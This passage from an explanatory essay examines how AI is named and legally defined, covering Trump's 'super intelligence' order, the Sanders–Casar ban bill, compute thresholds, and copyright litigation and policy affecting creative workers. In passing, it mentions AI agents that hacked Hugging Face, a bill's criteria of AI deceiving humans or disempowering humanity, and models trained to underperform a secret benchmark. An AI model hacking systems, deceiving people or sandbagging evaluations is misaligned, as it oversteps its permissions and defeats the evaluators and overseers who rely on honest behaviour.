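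Substitutes such as "extruding" aren't neutral either. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, criticise the double meanings in AI vocabulary. One such practice is what Luccioni and LaCroix call "glosslighting", which means using a familiar human word in a technical sense and benefiting from its everyday associations while denying that anyone intended them. "Extruding" also has everyday associations, which liken an image generator to a sausage machine.

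A dull name can also reassure people too much. Carrigan (2023) suggests in *AI is my big, strong friend* that people attribute threats to "artificial intelligence" partly because "machine learning" doesn't sound menacing. But the agents that hacked Hugging Face were products of machine learning, and they would have been just as hard to contain under another name.

### Is generative AI still separate from general AI?

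Bender argues that the term "AI" creates the illusion of one system that can predict protein shapes, play chess, translate and hold a conversation, when these systems are "all purpose-built". That is true of specialised chess and protein programs, but it no longer describes the leading general-purpose models well.

In July 2025, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Gemini is also the name of Google's chatbot, which people use for everyday tasks such as drafting emails. General-purpose models have since proved new theorems.

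"Generative" describes what a model produces and "general" describes the range of things it can do, so one model can be both. Whether Gemini counts as general AI depends on the definition, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collected several. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to enter an average American home and make coffee, a test that a system without a body would fail however good it was at mathematics.

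In January 2026, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji wrote that general AI was "far from reality". That may still be true by Wozniak's test, but calling a model "generative" no longer shows that its abilities are narrow.

The distinction between generative and general AI is still useful for some purposes. Midjourney, for example, is generative but not general. If a developer trains a model on a novelist's book without permission, the novelist has the same complaint whether or not the model can also prove theorems. Someone who fears losing control of AI should care more about how capable a model is and how much it can do without supervision than about whether it produces text or pictures.

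### Distinctions worth keeping

Steinbrueck quotes her colleague Daniel Leufer's sensible advice to be as specific as the point requires. "AI" is fine in a conversation about how much money technology companies are spending, but it is a poor choice when a claim is true of only some systems.

In a complaint about copied art, "generative AI" is better than "AI", and the name of the model is better still, because some developers train on licensed work. In an argument about electricity, the distinction between large and small models is more useful. Steinbrueck gives the example of "edge AI", small models that run on a device without an internet connection, such as the one that recognises a phone owner's face.

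She also separates models from products. A company decides whether to store its users' conversations, and a chatbot's flattery results partly from how the company designed it. A critic who blames "language models" for these things understates the company's responsibility. Some products people call AI, such as a tool for synchronising calendars, may only follow rules a programmer wrote.

Anyone who predicts harm from AI should also say whether they mean a product on sale now or a more capable system that companies may build later. The word "superintelligence" alone no longer makes that clear, because the US government now uses it for AI of every kind.

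Finally, writers should usually name whoever caused a harm, as Tucker recommends. "The magazine replaced its illustrator with Midjourney" is hardly longer than "AI took the illustrator's job", and it makes clear that the magazine made the decision.

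## How do governments name and define AI, and what follows?

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Six days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had unveiled a bill to ban "superintelligence". The order's term covers an ordinary spam filter, while the bill targets machines that rival or surpass people.

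Renaming AI doesn't by itself change what companies must do, because a law's scope depends on how it defines its terms. Legal definitions of AI differ, and some exclude software that newspapers would call AI.

### The order's reasons and reach

The order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), justifies the new name by saying that AI's capabilities "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old term came into use, and that "super intelligence" better captures their promise (Schwartz, 2026, *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*). A White House fact sheet adds that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

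The historical claim is unfair to the field's founders, whose goals in the 1955 Dartmouth proposal were at least as ambitious as what today's models can do.

Trump gave a simpler reason at the United Nations a week before he signed the order. He said the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake". Emily Bender and other critics also think the term is misleading, but they object to the word "intelligence".

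The order applies to agencies' letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy papers. It doesn't change existing laws, regulations, contracts or grants, the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Agencies don't have to correct old web pages either, according to Energy Department guidance described in EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term* (2026). A president can generally tell agencies how to write but can't change the wording of an act of Congress.

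For now, the order defines super intelligence as whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence. That definition, in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), is the one Trump used in an order of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The new name therefore covers the same technologies, including banks' fraud checks, mail-sorting software and spam filters. The order's reasons for the name, including that the technology exceeds what people envisioned in 1955, fit only the most advanced of these.

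The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and any changes to the existing definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November, but it is unclear whether he met it.

Until Congress acts, organisations that deal with the government have to keep track of two terms. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that "SI" will appear in federal documents while state laws, contracts and company policies still use "AI", and that the two may not always cover the same systems. Having two terms can also complicate searches, since an illustrators' group that looks for "artificial intelligence" on a federal website may find only an agency's older publications.

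### Selling the new name

Trump let users of his social network, Truth Social, choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". More than 50,000 people voted, and 65% preferred "super", according to Kitson (2026), in *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*. The poll doesn't show what Americans in general want, because Truth Social's users are disproportionately Trump's supporters and he didn't offer them the option of keeping "AI".

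Several commentators linked the order to AI's unpopularity. *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico's description of it as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, believes the White House is worried that the backlash against AI and data centres could hold back economic growth and help China. The White House says only that the government's name for the technology should reflect its "full promise and opportunities", a reason it could give whether or not AI's unpopularity prompted the change.

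Dubé doubts that the change will work. In *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), an AFP report carried by eNCA, he said that if "artificial" already frightens people, "'super' seems like something far more worrisome". He also told Newsweek that the new brand will confuse people unless the technology industry's leaders adopt it, because the industry already uses "super intelligence" in its older sense.

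These are one expert's predictions, but a pollster could easily test them by asking half of a sample about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "super intelligence". Langer and colleagues found that calling the same system an algorithm or AI changed how much people trusted it, so the new name might well have some effect, though their results don't show in which direction. A new name seems unlikely to do much about the things people say they fear, such as losing jobs.

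Using the name may also have become a test of loyalty. On 8 October, Trump warned that the White House would consider anyone who refused to use it an "ENEMY", but he didn't say what would happen to them. On 27 October, he promised to ban "AI" in "all relevant documents, and everything else". The September order doesn't require businesses, researchers or journalists to change their language, as Silverman (2026) notes in *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"*.

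Some companies have changed their wording anyway. Meta has used "super intelligence" in its communications, and Elon Musk uses it in his posts. A lobbyist told AFP he expected companies to use the term when talking to the administration, because this "isn't a fight you need to pick". If he is right, a company's choice of words will depend more on whom it is addressing than on what it thinks its software can do.

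### A bill against another superintelligence

The bill by Sanders and Casar would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence". It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Because the penalties are so severe, developers would need to know which systems the bill covers.

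A summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two ways for a system to qualify:

- It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The word "match" would extend the ban to general AI as well as superintelligence in the older sense. But press reports from the day of the bill's launch mention only systems that exceed human ability. Either the sponsors changed the wording after writing the summary or the reporters simplified it.

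The summary's definition also doesn't specify whether a system has to match an average person or an expert, or how many domains count as a broad range. The best general-purpose models prove new theorems and do software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A prosecutor could argue that they already match human performance across a broad enough range, and a developer could reply that they still can't do many things an ordinary office worker can.

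The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The libertarian magazine Reason objects, in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), that AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account. Deception is the hardest trait to justify as a criterion, because poker programs were bluffing professional players years before ChatGPT and nobody saw them as a threat to governments. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs, so he evidently doesn't intend to ban such programs, but courts would have to apply the bill as written.

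#### Where the two meanings collide

On the day Trump signed his order, his administration launched America.gov, a website that uses AI to answer questions about government programmes and benefits. In the new official language it runs on super intelligence. Someone could now argue as follows:

1. America.gov uses super intelligence to tell people about their benefits.
2. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence.
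3. So the bill would stop people from finding out about their benefits.

This is the same mistake as defending Midjourney by talking about tumours, but it is easier to make because the first premise uses the government's official word. The term is two words in the order ("super intelligence") and one in the bill, but both sound the same when spoken. Roll Call spelled it as one word when it quoted Trump telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

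People who fear superintelligence could make the opposite mistake. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) describes a new government body under the director of national intelligence, and they might take its name to mean that the United States had built, or was about to build, a machine far more capable than people. The name alone is not evidence of that, because the government would now use it even for a body that dealt only with spam filters.

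The order wouldn't change the legal meaning of the bill, because a court would apply the bill's own definition whatever agencies call their software. The confusion matters more in politics, where few people read definitions. Polls on whether the government should ban superintelligence will now be harder to interpret, because some respondents will picture a machine that could take over the world and others the chatbot on a government website.

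Trump's remarks about the word "artificial" are enough to explain the change of name. He could also have wanted to muddle the debate about a ban, since Sanders and Casar had announced their bill on 3 September, almost three weeks before his speech at the United Nations. But the timing is weak evidence of that motive.

### What existing definitions cover

The order borrows its definition of AI from a law that Congress enacted on 1 January 2021 to coordinate federal AI research. The definition covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments, but it doesn't mention making pictures or text. A spam filter clearly fits, since it predicts whether a message is junk and decides where to put it. An image generator fits less clearly. A lawyer could argue that it makes predictions because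 diffusion works by estimating noise, and agencies treat image generators as AI anyway. The wording evidently comes from a time when predictive AI was the main concern.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an "AI system" similarly but adds "content" to the list of outputs and requires the system to infer from its input how to produce those outputs. According to the Act's introductory notes, this excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 also exclude, for example, a chess program that uses traditional search and a scoring formula. On that reading, Deep Blue, one of the most famous AI systems, might not count as AI.

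The EU AI Act separately defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The law treats the model as a component, which becomes part of an AI system when a company adds what people need to use it, such as a chat interface. The Act can therefore put some duties on the company that trained the model and others on the company that built a product with it.

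A California law that applies only to generative AI requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It defines generative AI as AI that can produce "derived synthetic content", such as text, images, video and audio, that emulates the structure and characteristics of the AI's training data. This definition resembles the one in the Hollywood writers' contract.

The table applies these definitions to three products. The spam filter is an ordinary one that has learned from examples of junk mail.

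| Definition | Spam filter | Image generator | Model behind a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| US statute, and "super intelligence" in the 2026 order | Yes | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| EU "AI system" | Yes | Yes | Only as part of a product |
| EU "general-purpose AI model" | No | The model inside it may be, if it is large and versatile enough | Yes |
| California's "generative AI" | No | Yes | Yes |
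| "Artificial superintelligence" in the Sanders and Casar summary | No | No | Arguable for the most capable |

Small changes to a product can change how the law classifies it. A spam filter that blocks every message containing the words "lottery winner" follows a fixed rule written by a programmer, so it falls outside the EU definition of AI, though the user still sees an email in the junk folder. A filter that used a chatbot's model to sort messages would contain a general-purpose AI model under the EU Act.

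A broad definition of AI can come with light regulation. The EU counts spam filters as AI but imposes almost no duties on them, and the Commission cites them as an example of minimal risk. The strict rules apply to systems used for certain purposes, such as choosing whom to hire. In the United States, the statutory definition mostly determines what federal research programmes and advisory bodies deal with, so its breadth has little effect on private companies. It would matter much more if Congress used the same definition in a law overriding state AI rules.

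### Comparing software with people

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and reviewed policy documents to compare how researchers and policymakers defined AI. The researchers preferred definitions based on a system's technical functions, while policymakers more often compared systems with human thinking and behaviour.

A US defence law of 2018 takes the second approach, and its definition of AI includes systems "designed to think or act like a human". It is hard to say whether a spam filter fits that description. Under the 2021 definition, a filter that makes predictions counts as AI however it works and whether or not it resembles a person.

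Krafft and colleagues argued that technical definitions of AI include software people already use, while definitions that compare AI with humans apply best to hypothetical machines. They warned that policymakers who think of AI as human-like may worry too much about the future and neglect the harm existing systems are doing.

The EU Act and the 2021 US definition both follow the researchers' approach, so lawmakers have partly closed the gap. The Sanders and Casar bill returns to comparing machines with people. That is reasonable for its purpose, because its sponsors fear what machines that outperform people could do, and a list of technical functions wouldn't capture that. The argument that such comparisons apply mainly to hypothetical systems has also weakened since Krafft and colleagues wrote in 2019, when no program could hold a long conversation, write software and prove new theorems.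 Measuring a general-purpose model against people is now practical, though difficult.

Trump's order combines the two approaches. Its name compares software with people, and flatters the software, while its definition is purely technical.

### What each kind of definition misses

Even a very broad definition of AI can leave out harmful software. The algorithm that graded British students in 2020 probably wouldn't be an AI system under the EU Act, because officials decided how it would turn its inputs into grades. A legislator who wants to protect people from unfair automated decisions can define the kind of decision the law covers, whatever technique is used to make it. Some advocates of specific wording prefer terms like "automated system" mainly for this reason.

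Broad definitions also require someone to decide which of the many systems they cover need rules. A definition limited to generative AI avoids most of that work and suits a rule about labelling pictures. It works less well for rules on training data, because it singles out a kind of product rather than the conduct that artists complain about. California's disclosure rule doesn't cover a company that trains face-recognition software on photographs copied from social media, if the software only recognises faces, but it does cover a developer that trains an image generator entirely on licensed paintings. Requiring that developer to disclose its data may be right, since disclosure is how outsiders can find out that the data is licensed.

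The boundary isn't always clear either. Google DeepMind's weather model GenCast produces possible future weather patterns that resemble those in its training data. Lawyers would have to decide whether these count as "synthetic content", but the law's drafters presumably weren't thinking of weather forecasts.

#### Counting computation

Some rules define the models they cover by how much computation was used to train them. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required companies to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs extra safety testing, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

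For a language model, a common estimate of the total is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in training. The 6 comes from the way training works. Each parameter needs about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the program works out how to correct it.

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about

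$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, so it falls below the EU's threshold. If the developer trains it on twice as much text, the total is $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ and the model crosses the line, though it may be only slightly better.

Regulators like these thresholds because a developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, and because models trained with more computation have usually been more capable. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, which can't afford that much computation. Regulators can apply these thresholds without defining intelligence.

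But developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computation. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, V3, that competed with the leading chatbots. It uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Companies can also train a small model on a stronger model's answers, or run a model for much longer on each question after training. The EU Act partly allows for this, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds.

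Compute thresholds have little to do with copying, which is a problem for creative workers. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use a lower figure, $10^{23}$ operations, as a sign that a model may be general-purpose. The developers of an early version of Stable Diffusion reported using about 150,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 chips. If the chips ran at a third of their maximum speed, which is fairly typical, training took roughly $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. So one of the models that started the artists' protests would probably have fallen below even the lower threshold. Newer image generators are often much larger, but someone can adapt an existing model to a particular illustrator's style in a few hours on a home computer.

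#### Testing what a model can do

The alternative is to test a model's abilities directly. In June 2026 Trump signed another order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a voluntary scheme for the most advanced models, known as frontier models. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a secret benchmark to decide which models qualify, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Unlike a compute threshold, this test should include small models that are unusually capable and exclude large ones that are mediocre.

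Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to do badly on the test or to keep its score just below the cutoff, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA has classified a model correctly. Developers can at least ask in advance whether a model they are working on is likely to count. After release, a model may still do something that nobody thought to test. An illustrator also couldn't use the benchmark, or a compute threshold, to find out whose pictures a developer had used.

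## What has the creative workers' campaign changed in law?

By December 2026 the campaign had won laws against unauthorised copies of performers and some rules on disclosing training data. It had also helped to hold off plans in Britain and Australia to let developers train on people's work without permission. It had not won a general rule that developers must get permission before training, though courts in the United States were still deciding whether existing copyright law requires this.

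### Fair use

US copyright law generally forbids copying a work without permission, but it makes an exception for "fair use". A judge weighs four factors:

1. the purpose of the copying, especially whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work
2. the nature of the work
3. how much of it the user copied
4. the effect on the market for the work.

Quoting a paragraph of a novel in a review is a typical fair use. Novels, songs and paintings are creative works, so the second factor tends to favour their authors. Copying a whole work often counts against the copier under the third factor, but two judges decided in 2025 that developers could reasonably copy whole books for training. Most of the argument is about the first factor, the purpose and character of the use, and the fourth, its effect on the market for the work.

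Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026) counts more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies by June 2026, most of them over copyright. Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) reports another eight AI copyright suits that month.

### Two judges on competition

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within two days of each other. Both called it highly transformative, but they disagreed about whether it should matter legally that a model's output competes with human authors.

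In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company behind the chatbot Claude over its use of books. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, noting that the authors didn't claim Claude gave users copies of their work. He also found it fair use for Anthropic to buy millions of printed books, scan them and throw away the paper. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries to keep in a permanent collection, and he held that this was not fair use.

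The authors also complained that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria thought this comparison missed the point, because a single person can use a model to produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. He took seriously the theory of market dilution, under which a model can damage the market for a romance novel without copying a sentence of it, by producing large numbers of competing romances. He expected that in many cases this would make unlicensed training illegal. But the 13 authors suing Meta had offered almost no evidence of dilution, so Meta won.

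The theory matters to creative workers because it brings their loss of income into copyright law, which otherwise deals mainly with copying. The evidence is now better. For example, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that a growing share of sales goes to self-published novels with substantial AI text. But an author still has to connect her losses to the copying of her own books. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright novels would have led to much the same competition, the unlicensed copying didn't cause her losses.

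The law professor Matthew Sag makes a related objection in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), arguing that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative harm to authors as a group. Copyright belongs to the owner of a particular work, whereas dilution might take a few sales from each of ten thousand novelists without replacing any one book. That is a good reason to think a tax or a collective payment would suit the problem better than lawsuits, but it doesn't show that the harm is imaginary.

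### What the $1.5 billion paid for

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so the company could have owed far more than it could pay. It agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan of what is left for each book:

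| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three authors who sued | −$45,000 |
| Left for claimants | $1,377,538,692 |
| Divided by 440,490 claimed works | **$3,127 per work** |

The list of eligible works has 482,460 titles. If someone had claimed every one, the payment would have been about $2,855.

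An author whose publisher still holds the rights normally gets half, or about $1,564. The settlement's official site, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, says that the first instalment is about 70% of each award, or roughly $1,095 for this author, and that the first payments were expected in the week of 23 November. Publishers can receive large sums because they own rights in so many books. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and could receive about $21 million.

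Many authors get nothing from the settlement because it covers only books with a registered copyright, and some writers discovered that their publishers had never registered their books. They can still sue, because the settlement affects only the works on its list.

The settlement covers claims over acquiring and copying the books up to August 2025. Authors keep the right to sue over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic does later. Anthropic told the court that none of its commercially released language models had trained on the two pirated collections, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Press reports nonetheless described the money as payment for training. The Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026), for example, refers to Anthropic's "using pirated copies of their works to train its Claude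 chatbot".

The settlement is a strong deterrent to piracy but a much weaker precedent for requiring authors' consent. At $20 a copy, Anthropic could have bought every book on the list for under $10 million, less than a hundredth of what it is paying. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) notes that Alsup's ruling still lets companies train on books they acquire legally. A developer could comply by buying a copy and scanning it without asking the author, who would earn one royalty, or nothing if the copy was second-hand.

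### The first appeal, and the cases still open

On 29 September 2026 a US appeals court ruled for the first time on whether AI training can be fair use. The developer, Ross Intelligence, lost, but its product was a search tool for lawyers, not generative AI. Ross had built it using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law in court decisions. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court held that 2,243 of the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them wasn't fair because it was building a competitor to Westlaw.

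The court "went out of its way" to say that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. An illustrators' group that announced "Court rules AI training illegal" would therefore be making the mistake described earlier, treating a ruling about one kind of AI as a ruling about all AI. The reasoning may still carry over in part. Ross used Westlaw's work to compete with Westlaw, and creative workers say that image and text generators do the same to them. However, a generator has many uses that don't compete with any particular illustrator.

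The most closely watched case is in New York, where *The New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. In September both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and he had not ruled by mid-November. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, counts 56 briefs from outsiders. Publishers, record labels and the actors' and writers' unions back the plaintiffs. OpenAI's supporters include Midjourney and technology lobbies, but also library associations and the Authors Alliance.

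The Justice Department also supports OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. At the US legal minimum of $750 per work for ordinary infringement, damages would come to $8.1 billion, though a court might not count every article separately.

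Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. Anthropic argues that training on lyrics is fair use and that users are responsible if Claude reproduces any (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). At one hearing, the judge suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later one, she called the company's arguments "slippery" because she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). A judge has also dismissed claims over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs, but the publishers may revise them and try again (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

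### Song lyrics in Munich

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, in its case against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs almost exactly in answer to simple requests. OpenAI said the model had generated the lyrics afresh, but the court decided that the model had memorised them and that its parameters therefore contained copies. European courts don't use the American fair use test, but European law does let developers copy works to analyse them. The court held that this permission doesn't cover keeping the works inside a model.

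A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion, holding that the model itself was not an infringing copy because it didn't store Getty Images' pictures. Getty had dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

These rulings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can memorise a famous lyric that appears thousands of times in its training data while keeping no recoverable trace of most photographs that appear there only once. The Munich approach therefore helps the writers of hit songs more than an unknown illustrator whose work affected the model only slightly.

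### Laws that have passed

Legislatures have done most for performers. In March 2024 Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act, which added a person's voice to the things that nobody may use commercially without consent. The act covers imitations, and companies can also be liable for distributing software whose main purpose is to copy a particular person's voice or likeness without permission.

California followed in September 2024 with two laws on digital replicas. One makes a contract term unenforceable if it lets an employer use a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person, lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the uses, and was agreed without a lawyer or union negotiating for the performer. The quoted phrase matches the wording of the actors' 2023 contract, so part of what SAG-AFTRA won by striking now protects performers outside the union. The other law requires consent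 from a dead performer's estate for many uses of a replica.

New York has a similar law on contracts. In December 2025 the state also began to address characters like Tilly Norwood that aren't based on a particular person, by requiring advertisers to disclose when they use a synthetic performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is trivial for a national advertising campaign. The disclosure rule gives actors no say over whether an advertiser replaces them.

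Laws on digital replicas are easier to pass than rules on training because many technology companies accept them. A developer can agree to block imitations of a singer and still train on her recordings. OpenAI and YouTube endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would give everyone a right to control replicas of their voice and likeness.

#### Disclosure of training data

California's disclosure law has required developers of generative AI to summarize their datasets since January 2026. Developers must name the sources or owners of the datasets and state whether the data includes copyrighted material and whether they bought or licensed any of the data, but they don't have to list individual works. A federal bill that Adam Schiff introduced in 2024 would have required developers to report, at least 30 days before releasing a model, the copyrighted works they used, but Congress didn't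 pass it.

The European Union has gone a little further. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to have a policy for respecting copyright. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. On the Commission's form, developers list large datasets and the websites that supplied the most material, so an illustrator whose pictures are on a small personal site probably won't find it there.

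An artist's pictures may be in an AI model's training data lawfully. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the rights in a form that software can read. This rule is an opt-out exception for text and data mining. The British and Australian disputes are about whether to adopt something like it.

### Britain's opt-out plan

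British law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed to let AI companies train commercially on any work they could lawfully access, unless the owner opted out. It said this would give developers certainty and that new transparency rules would help owners enforce their choice.

Creative workers objected that they would have to opt out, instead of developers having to ask permission. A photographer would have to find every website showing her pictures and get each one to add an opt-out signal. The plan would also have done little for works that developers had already copied.

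In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. Ed Newton-Rex, who started the large petition against unlicensed training, organised it. According to the Copyright Alliance's *The Global Creative Community Stands Unified Against Unchecked AI Use*, the silence represented the effect the musicians expected the plan to have on their livelihoods. The 12 track titles spell out "The British Government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies."

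The main parliamentary fight was over a different demand, that developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, tried to add copyright rules to a bill on the use of data, which didn't include the opt-out plan. Her later amendments would have required the disclosure. She argued that copyright owners couldn't enforce the existing law without knowing who had copied their work. In May 2025 the Lords backed her by 272 votes to 125. The House of Commons, where the government has a large majority, rejected the change. The Lords repeatedly sent the bill back with new versions before giving way in June.

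The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act left out Kidron's rule but obliged the government to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months. Ministers had hoped their plan would be a compromise, but only 3% of those who filled in the government's online consultation questionnaire supported it, while about 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. People who answer such a questionnaire aren't typical of the public.

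In its report of March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option and wanted more evidence before changing the law. This was a success for creative workers, because the government had begun with a clear plan and a majority large enough to pass it. The campaign stopped a new exception, but it did not win disclosure or a better way to enforce existing rights. Copyright law is also national, so a British licence requirement may not apply to a developer who trains in another country, as Getty found.

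### Australia says no, then reconsiders

In October 2025 the Australian government ruled out a text and data mining exception. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no company should use Australian work to train AI without the artist's control, including over the price. "Anything less, is theft," he added, in a statement quoted by the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of copyright owners' groups.

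That month, AI companies offered a fund for creative workers as an alternative, according to *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026). By September the government was considering something similar. *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (Information Age, 2026) reported that leaked proposals would allow training on local content. A letter to Albanese published by the News Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, describes a "safe harbor" that would protect developers from copyright claims if they paid into a pool or made a set number of deals with copyright owners.

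The government was also considering two kinds of licence that would cover many works at once:

- Under a statutory licence, the law itself gives permission and developers pay a fee. A novelist could expect some money but couldn't refuse.
- Under extended collective licensing, an organisation representing many authors negotiates a licence that also covers authors who never joined it. A novelist can usually withdraw her books, but she has to know about the scheme and act.

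Either option might pay people whose work no developer would bother to license individually. Artists who mainly want compensation could reasonably accept one, but those who insist on consent could not. In their letters, the copyright owners reject all these options, saying they would destroy the growing market for voluntary licences. That is a serious concern for a large publisher with lawyers and a catalogue to sell, but it is less clear what the voluntary market offers an illustrator with 200 drawings.

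All 23 members of a British coalition wrote to the Australian government to oppose an opt-out, according to *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (Creators' Rights Alliance, 2026). *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that in a poll of 1,524 Australians for the country's recording industry association, 78% wanted to keep the rule that AI companies need permission, and 9% wanted to remove it. Most American polls on "AI" lack a question this specific. But the association has an interest in the answer, and people might respond differently to a question that offered artists guaranteed payment instead of a veto.

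As of early November, the government had not published a draft law. When it refused an exception in 2025, it made a policy decision, which is easier to reverse than a statute.

### When a ban on state "AI" laws threatened singers

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws "regulating artificial intelligence models" and related systems for ten years. Lawyers call it pre-emption when a national law overrides state laws. Supporters said companies couldn't comply with 50 different sets of rules.

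The bill used the broad statutory definition of AI that Trump later adopted in his "super intelligence" order, so it reached far beyond rules on chatbots and threatened protections that singers and actors had recently won. It exempted general laws that treated AI like any other technology. Tennessee could have argued that the ELVIS Act's ban on imitating voices was exempt because it applied equally to human impressionists. That argument would have been harder to make for the part of the act aimed at voice-copying software.

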